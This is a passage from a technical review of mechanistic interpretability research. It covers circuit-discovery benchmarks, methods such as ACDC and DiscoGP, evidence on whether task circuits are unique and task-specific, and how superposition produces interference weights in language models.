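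*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. The highest CPR scores mostly came from combining methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes one such combination, which uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a learned mask. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, averaging four methods gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team got especially good CMD scores partly by discarding edges that help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others.

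In September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues criticise the measure because very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide low scores at others, and because large circuits dominate the average. A random ranking gets about 0.25 because the largest circuit is the whole model.

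Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Arora and colleagues' published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, using whole components as nodes. Arora and colleagues' circuits had the higher CPR, but their average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random edge rankings in the original benchmark had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75. The leaderboard is a reasonable guide for finding components that promote the right answer, but CMD is the relevant measure for finding a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, and JuntaLearner does better on it.

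### Six inputs

ACDC can't begin until a researcher has supplied six things. A weight-based circuit needs fewer:

| Input | In the 68-edge greater-than run | Needed for a weight-based circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Attention heads, split into queries, keys and values, and MLP blocks | Yes, the researcher must choose the features |
| Prompts | 100 sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | No |
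| Corrupted prompts | Similar sentences with start years ending in 01 | No |
| Metric | Probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones | No |
| Ablation | Activations from the corrupted prompts | No |
| Threshold | 0.01585 | Not by definition, but in practice for ignoring small weights |

The "no" entries apply only to the edges, because researchers usually still run the network on many inputs to find out what its features represent.

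For a task circuit, these inputs help define the task. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name.

A method can work without some of the inputs. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find circuits without corrupted prompts. They calculate how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, averaging over several paraphrases of each prompt to reduce the effect of wording. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the prompts share, and rank components by how much they contribute to those directions. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads were all in the hand-found circuit. The method still requires task prompts and a differentiable loss, and the researchers used corrupted activations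 to evaluate the results.

### Weights pruned for a task

Some researchers use "weight circuit" for a kind of task circuit. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks for a model's individual weights as well as for the edges of its graph. Training aims for a small circuit that gives the model's answers, while the removed part does no better than chance. DiscoGP sets whatever it removes to zero.

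For the indirect-object task, it kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit chose the right name 100% of the time, and the rest of the model did so 49% of the time. ACDC's circuit scored 52% on the same test, where guessing would give 50%. Yu and colleagues conclude that ACDC's circuit is not faithful. A safer conclusion is that it is not faithful when the missing edges are set to zero. ACDC selected its circuit by replacing those edges with activations from corrupted prompts, which removes less information than zeros do.

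Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, extended DiscoGP to models that process speech. They describe weight circuits as subsets of a model's parameters that are responsible for particular functions or tasks. A weight belongs to the curve circuit because it connects two chosen features. In DiscoGP, it belongs to the circuit because keeping it helps with the task, so a new task can produce a new set of weights even though the model hasn't changed. (This also differs from training a model to have few non-zero weights in the first place.)

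Yu and colleagues' results show how much the set can change. One of their tasks tests whether GPT-2 small matches a pronoun such as "themselves" to its noun in number, and another tests whether it matches in gender. The circuits for these two tasks shared 18% of their edges, but of all the weights in either circuit, only 0.9% were in both. Across six pairs of grammatical tasks, the overlap in weights ranged from 0.9% to 6.1%. Some of the difference may come from the search itself, since repeated runs can also produce different circuits.

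Wei and colleagues' experiments include a check similar to the test on reset networks. They searched for circuits in networks whose weights were random and had never been trained. One task was to identify which of 15 vowels a speaker had pronounced:

| Accuracy on new recordings | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full trained model with a trained classifier | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| Circuit from the trained model | 89.2% | 85.6% |
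| Circuit from a random network | 77.3% | 74.3% |

The circuits from trained models were about 11 or 12 percentage points more accurate than those from random networks, which is evidence that they use something the models had learned. But a random network has learned nothing, so the accuracy of its circuits must come from the choice of which weights and edges to keep. Both kinds of circuit from Wav2Vec 2.0 also beat the full trained model by a wide margin. High accuracy alone therefore can't show that the model was already using the circuit.

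## Whether a task has one circuit, and whether the circuit belongs to the task

Wei and colleagues found fairly accurate circuits even in untrained networks, so a trained network may contain many accurate circuits. Researchers still tend to speak of "the" circuit for a task. Speaking this way assumes both uniqueness (only one circuit in the model meets the criteria) and specificity (the circuit matters more for this task than for others).

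The definition of a task circuit doesn't guarantee that a task has only one circuit or that the circuit belongs to the task. In the earlier model with two identical routes, each route is a perfectly faithful circuit, and the two share no nodes. Only the circuit that contains both routes is both complete and minimal. But researchers rarely test both criteria, and the indirect-object circuit failed the hardest completeness test.

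### Counting the explanations of a toy network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations can meet a criterion, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

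They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". An interpretation assigns a gate to every neuron, and it is valid if the gates' values match the neurons' activations. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

Starting from the algorithm didn't yield a unique explanation. For each of two XOR algorithms, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

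When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one such circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

The figure of 85 overstates how many real rivals there are. A circuit only had to produce the right outputs to be counted, so adding a useless neuron to a working circuit gives a second one, and two redundant routes count separately. The many interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they are incompatible accounts of the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that someone would need to show why.

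### Two indirect-object circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They learned masks for the model's edges with Yu and colleagues' method, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting circuits for the indirect-object task were:

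| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 different edges they contain in total, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. When the researchers repeated the search 20 times, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

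Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and a circuit needs a difference of 5 to choose the right name reliably. Any five edges are enough, which gives 252 possible five-edge circuits, and some pairs have no edges in common. Chen and colleagues prove that circuits with low overlap exist under similar assumptions, including that edge contributions roughly add up.

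Which sets of edges count as circuits depends on the criterion. In the same example, if a circuit had to reproduce the model's full difference of 10, only the set of all ten edges would pass. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with another mask-learning method, a stricter criterion also made the circuits from repeated runs more alike, though still far from identical. The lowest overlap between runs was 6% when training rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when it rewarded matching the model's predictions for every possible next token.

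The 11 edges shared by all 20 circuits might be a core that every solution needs. They are enough on their own to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues cut them to three edges, which still produce it 86.7% of the time. These edges run from the embeddings to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output.

This result is strange because L10H7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the correct name in the intact model. Zero ablation probably explains it. Without inputs to its queries and keys, the head can't select a position, so it spreads its attention evenly and lowers the logit of every name in the sentence. Because "John" appears twice, its logit falls further than that of "Mary". If so, the three edges produce the right answer through a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use.

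Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable, but their experiment doesn't show this for the original task. When they prohibited all three edges, their search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. When they grouped the sentences by which name comes first, they found accurate circuits without the core for each group. But this grouping makes the task easier, because the right name is always in the same place within a group and a circuit can find it without detecting which name is repeated.

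### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead examines differences that arise when only the words in the prompts change. The task is to copy from a sequence of random words, which is what induction heads do. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target.

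The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each of five models in each condition, which gave 75 circuits. The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits at first seemed specialised. In the four bigger models, circuits found on rare words were larger than those found on common words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rare words scored 92.1% on common words, while those found on common words scored only 71.7% on rare ones. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped 1 to 3 percentage points more than circuits from different bands, but this difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

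To find out whether the differences matter, the researchers sorted edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. They first tested the edges common to all five, then added the remaining edges of one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on every band.

| Model | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Circuit accuracy recovered by these edges alone | Gain from the other edges on other bands, relative to their own band |
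|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the other edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the rest. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The paper calls this "phantom specialization".

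The last row also shows that the edges common to all five conditions are far from sufficient in the largest model. A looser core, made up of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in the four larger models. The stable core is therefore the set of edges found in most conditions, and any particular circuit lacks many of them.

Repeated runs on the same band gave a similar result. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, but each circuit did about as well on the data from the other runs as on the data from its own run.

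The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another, both within a band and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time in both cases. These figures are limited evidence for a shared mechanism because they come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the activation may already contain the answer.

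The one real effect of word frequency is that the models settle on their prediction later for rare words, 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The researchers interpret this as the same circuit taking longer.

The choice of test can hide the differences between circuits. Suppose a head has 40 outgoing edges and ACDC keeps one of them. An edge-level test preserves only that edge, while a source-level test preserves all 40 because the head is in the circuit. For the edges common to all five conditions, switching from the edge-level test to the source-level test raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. An incomplete list of edges can therefore score nearly perfectly on a source-level test. Wang and colleagues' score for their circuit has a similar weakness, because they knocked out only whole heads.

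The study distinguishes three possible causes of the variation. The search may be unstable, many small subgraphs may be equally good, or the model may have several independent mechanisms. The results support the first two. To establish the third, researchers would have to ablate several circuits together.

The study also lacks a positive control, a case in which the mechanisms are known to differ. The researchers tried to create one by asking the models to copy in reverse, but the models' accuracy was 0%. Their tests might therefore miss a real difference between mechanisms.

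### Overlap depends on what is compared

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* examines whether two models share a circuit. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One task is to prove "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero.

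When the connections in each circuit were grouped by layer and type, the overlap between the two models' ten highest-scoring groups was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random choice weighted by the scores. The overlap between their ten highest-scoring attention heads was 0.666. The two models seemed to use many of the same heads, with different connections between them.

But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking whichever head came first in its list. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. The July 2026 abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* described the set of heads as stable, but the later version corrects this.

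The tie-breaking result shows a problem with measuring overlap, but it is little evidence of whether a single model has one circuit. A head's number is only a label, so two separately trained models could use the same algorithm with differently numbered heads. Even a high overlap needs to be compared with a random baseline. Repeated extractions from one model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

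The ranking of training conditions by circuit size was more stable. It stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction and when they treated queries and keys as separate nodes. However, two circuits of the same size can contain different parts. The paper recommends reporting the graph type, the extraction rule, the threshold, the rule for ties and a random baseline.

### One task or several

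A search for a single circuit also assumes that the model handles every prompt in the dataset in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this is false. They mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset and ran EAP-IG on it. One task was addition. The other was to remember which object is in which box. After a prompt that puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, for example, the model has to name the object in box D. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 1 means that the circuit matches the model:

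| Dataset used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but a single circuit from the mixture does well on both tasks. It shares 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the boxes circuit, while 2% are in neither. It seems to be two circuits joined together, which can't be inferred from its high score.

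The same could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues created 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
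|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, three models** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in the list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. The 86 pairs in the middle are ambiguous. The two mechanisms may only partly overlap, or one variant may need everything the other needs plus something extra, as adding three numbers might compared with adding two.

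All nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred in both directions, which agrees with the finding that word frequency doesn't change the copying mechanism. The failures on other tasks make these copying results more convincing, because they show that a transfer test can detect differences. Counting shared edges is less informative. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

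Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores every edge on every prompt, then clusters prompts with similar scores. When prompts from different tasks were mixed, it separated them completely. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it also mostly separated the variants, although the researchers specified the number of groups. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

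**Families of indirect-object prompts.** Franco and colleagues used their ACC++ method to trace a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits form clusters. The clusters depend strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The clusters correspond to different ways of finding the right name, and the same heads receive different signals in different clusters. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues' circuit is more faithful for one order of names than for the other.

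Other sentences seem to fall outside the published algorithm entirely. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses variants in which "Mary" appears two or three times. A model that discarded repeated names would have no name left, and one that suppressed the most frequent name would answer "John" when "Mary" appeared three times. But when Wang and colleagues tested sentences with both names repeated, GPT-2 small still usually preferred the correct one, so something beyond the simple rule must produce these answers.

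### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A task's circuit could be unique without being specific to that task, if the model needed the same components for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

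1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The units were either components (heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits.
3. They calculated reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If 18 of a prompt's 20 components are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 90%.
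4. On 200 new prompts, they set the task's circuit to zero and measured the fall in accuracy, then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference is the specificity gap. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without another task's circuit, the gap is 1 point.

They repeated the experiment with RelP, a related method that calculates gradients differently, and with mean ablation.

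| Units and method | Median reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of components are consistent, because much the same components recur from prompt to prompt. But they are hardly specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but less consistent, because few neurons recur across its prompts.

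The circuits lack specificity because circuits for different tasks overlap. The component circuits that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an overlap of 0.23. The choice of method therefore affects which components are in the circuit more than the choice of task does.

MLP blocks explain much of why the gap is close to zero in Gemma 2 2B. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit is limited to 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, so any two circuits must overlap heavily. But the gap is also close to zero in Llama-3.2-3B, where heads make up at least half of every task's circuit, so MLP blocks can't fully explain it. In that model, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belong to all six circuits. One of those heads mostly attends to the beginning of the text.

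Excluding the shared components doesn't isolate the part of a circuit that belongs to the task either. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's, they usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

### Heads shared by related tasks

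Earlier work had suggested that components are more specific. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two circuits share 78% of their attention heads. Both tasks require the model to select an answer from a list that includes wrong answers, so it makes sense that they share most of their heads. Preliminary work on tasks unlike these, such as naming a country's capital, found almost no overlap with the indirect-object circuit.

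The two studies are easier to reconcile because the 78% refers only to heads, while many of the components that Li and Subramani found in every circuit are MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks in place when they tested the indirect-object circuit, so a block that every task needs could not count against that circuit's specificity. Merullo and colleagues also looked for heads with path patching in a different model.

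Li and Subramani's objection is still a good one. A high overlap between two related tasks shows that they share an algorithm only if unrelated tasks overlap much less. The preliminary comparisons provide some evidence that they do, but Merullo and colleagues did not trace a full circuit for any of the unrelated tasks.

### Replies in defence of task circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests treating the circuits for a task as an equivalence class, a set of different subgraphs that do the same thing. Researchers would run the search several times and report the edges found in most runs. This works well for copying, where those edges recover almost all of the accuracy. The evidence is weaker for the indirect-object task, where the edges common to 20 circuits may get the right answer only because of the ablation.

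In a more pragmatic defence, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets us predict or control a model, even if others would work equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. But circuits that give the same outputs on the task prompts can predict different effects of an intervention, so they aren't interchangeable if the aim is to edit a model. In the model with two routes, for example, the two single-route circuits lead to opposite predictions about removing a₁.

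One reply on specificity is that heads and MLP blocks are too large as units. Results for neurons and features support this. Using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of features had an average specificity gap of 28% of the original accuracy, compared with 30% for neurons and about zero for components. The study of Lean proofs also found task-specific parts at a fine scale. Some of its tasks combine simpler ones, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In the sparse model, removing the neurons and attention channels used only for the combined tasks reduced accuracy on those tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed above 99%.

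But circuits made of finer units vary more from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, compared with more than 90% for components on every task. On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recur in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features selecting the name differ between prompts. A fixed list of features would then miss the part of the computation that produces the answer, even if the model follows the same rule every time.

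Li and Subramani also acknowledge that reuse may reflect how models work rather than a failure of the method. A model that can use the same components for many tasks may generalise better than one that learns each task separately. The list of components would then not distinguish one task from another. Franco and colleagues' results fit this view. When they gave models indirect-object sentences in several languages, the circuits shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to a language.

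Reuse is most informative when a component does the same job in each task, as L10H7 seems to. The output of induction heads, however, serves a different purpose in the indirect-object circuit than on repeated text, so someone who recognised these heads from other tasks would still have to find out what they do in the indirect-object task.

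## Whether weights alone can identify a circuit: superposition, interference and sparse weights

Different searches can find different circuits for the same task, so naming a task doesn't identify a circuit. People who read a circuit from weights will get the same edges if they pick the same features. But those edges show what the model does only if it uses the connections with large weights, and some large weights in a transformer are side effects of how the model stores its features.

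### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than a space has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. A model can tolerate the overlap if the features are rarely active together.

Suppose a model stores features for Hebrew text, Python code and recipes in a residual stream with two dimensions. It spreads them as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees:

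- Hebrew is (1, 0).
- Python is (−0.5, 0.866).
- Recipes is (−0.5, −0.866).

In a later layer, each feature has one neuron that reads along its direction. The virtual weight from the Hebrew feature to the Hebrew neuron is 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. The weight to the Python neuron is 1×(−0.5) + 0×0.866 = −0.5, and it is the same for every other mismatched pair.

| Active features | Hebrew neuron | Python neuron | Recipes neuron |
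|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew only | 1 | −0.5, so 0 after the ReLU | −0.5, so 0 after the ReLU |
| Hebrew and Python | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, so 0 after the ReLU |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the overlap and the later layer recovers the feature exactly. If Hebrew and Python never occur together, the weight of −0.5 between them never changes the output. If they occur together, as in a program with Hebrew comments, the overlap halves both activations.

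Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that the Hebrew feature inhibits the Python feature. The two pathways for dog heads in InceptionV1 also inhibit each other, but there the inhibition seems to be part of the algorithm. A weight of −0.5 doesn't show whether the inhibition is part of the algorithm or a side effect of superposition. An interference weight is a virtual weight that comes from superposition and is useless or harmful on real data.

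### A toy model with a known circuit

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the same situation with more features. Their informal note from Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. They train a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the features' activations, b is a bias for each feature, and WᵀW is the matrix of virtual weights. The intended circuit connects each feature to itself, so the researchers know which weights belong to it. The change in loss when they remove a weight predicts whether that weight belongs to the circuit. Removing a weight in the circuit raises the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

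In two networks trained from different random starts, the weights of the intended circuit were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In this toy model, the size of a weight is a good guide to whether it is real or due to interference, but this was not true in the one-layer language model that prompted the study. The researchers therefore built a harder toy model, which compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions and has to reproduce a more complicated set of connections. In that model, real and interference weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them.

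Measuring every weight's effect on the loss is impractical for a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs. The note compares some measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target and how often it has any effect. These miss some real weights but look much more promising when the aim is to keep the weights that matter most for the loss.

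One weight can also belong to two circuits. Suppose a model stores feature A as positive values and feature B as negative values in a single dimension, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. Olah, Turner and Conerly use this example to question whether a model's weights are always a sum of separate weights for separate circuits.

### Interference in a trained language model

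In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder plus an error term and multiplied out all the weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave 331 million virtual weights.

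Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "ACETYLCHOL" and "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers see no reason for this weight to be large except superposition. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so the problem can't come from misinterpreting a feature.

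The study gives each weight two scores:

- **Effectiveness** estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight.
- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. A negative value means that the weight is harmful.

For a weight *w* that leads directly to a logit, effectiveness is:

½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

Here *s* is the activation of the source and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Suppose "IN" has a weight of 3 to "utions", which typically has a probability of 0.0001 after "IN", and a weight of 1 to "E", which typically has a probability of 0.2. With *s* = 1, the weight to "utions" scores about 0.0005 and the weight to "E" scores 0.08. The smaller weight is far more effective because its target is a plausible next token.

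In the real model, the weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

Large weights are sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were to punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. By contrast, a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the ranking, but some harmful weights stayed near the top.

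A third feature fires on line breaks in computer code. Where in the text a line break occurs has little net effect on the feature, although its largest positive weights, which come from token positions, suggest otherwise. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The most useful weights were negative ones, which keep the feature from firing on other kinds of white space.

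Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, by at least ten to one over the most harmful weights. Removing many of the least effective weights would do little damage. The full model has a loss of 3.38.

| Virtual weights removed, least effective first | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

This still leaves many weights to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these only slightly. The researchers estimate that the top 2.43% of weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that better features, rather than a better way of ranking the weights, would give a sparser model.

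### The data return

Both Anthropic studies can separate real weights from interference, but neither does it from the weights alone, because the loss depends on the data. For a weight that leads directly to a token's logit, removing it changes the loss at one position by:

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if that token really does come next

Suppose w = 2, s = 1 and p = 0.1. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 when the token doesn't come next and raises it by 1.91 when it does. Whether the weight is helpful then depends on how often the token comes next in the text:

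| How often the token comes next | Average change in loss without the weight | The weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.09 | Harmful |
| 4.5% of the time | 0 | Neutral |
| 10% of the time | +0.11 | Helpful |

The weight is 2 in every row, and the rest of the model is also the same. A definition that excludes interference weights has to refer to a dataset, which the 2020 definition doesn't do.

The other definition in the toy-model note has the same problem. It defines interference as the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights the model would have if it had enough room for every feature. To find those ideal weights, a researcher would have to train a larger model on data.

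This dependence on data is much weaker than a task circuit's. Helpfulness is an average over the training text, so researchers don't have to choose a behaviour, write corrupted prompts or pick a wrong answer to compare with the right one. Two researchers with the same model, features and training data should agree about which weights are helpful, though they might disagree about how helpful a weight has to be to count as part of the circuit.

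A description that includes every weight doesn't pick out a circuit. A defender of the original definition could still keep all the weights, including the useless ones, because they are real connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Someone predicting a model's behaviour on such unusual inputs may need the weights that have no use on ordinary text. Olah, Turner and Conerly think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, though they aren't fully convinced.

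### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. According to two lines of work from late 2026, neurons are easier to interpret than they seemed. If so, a weight-based circuit could use the model's own neurons as nodes, instead of features from a transcoder or sparse autoencoder, which only approximates the model.

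In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says the figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as one job.

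Cammarata helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons could recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now calls that a misreading, because no later neuron uses the combination. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, but in a version retrained with architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. The retrained model has the same size and training data, so limited capacity can't explain why the original was hard to interpret.

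Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that expand to detect related features during training. One neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without that history, the neuron would seem to have unrelated meanings.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more systematically in a newer Qwen model. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its groups of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

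The small share of active neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons are needed for each token in 23 open models when loss is allowed to rise by 2.9% in each. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This suggests that a complete circuit for even one token would be very large, though it doesn't test whether each neuron has only one function.

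In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

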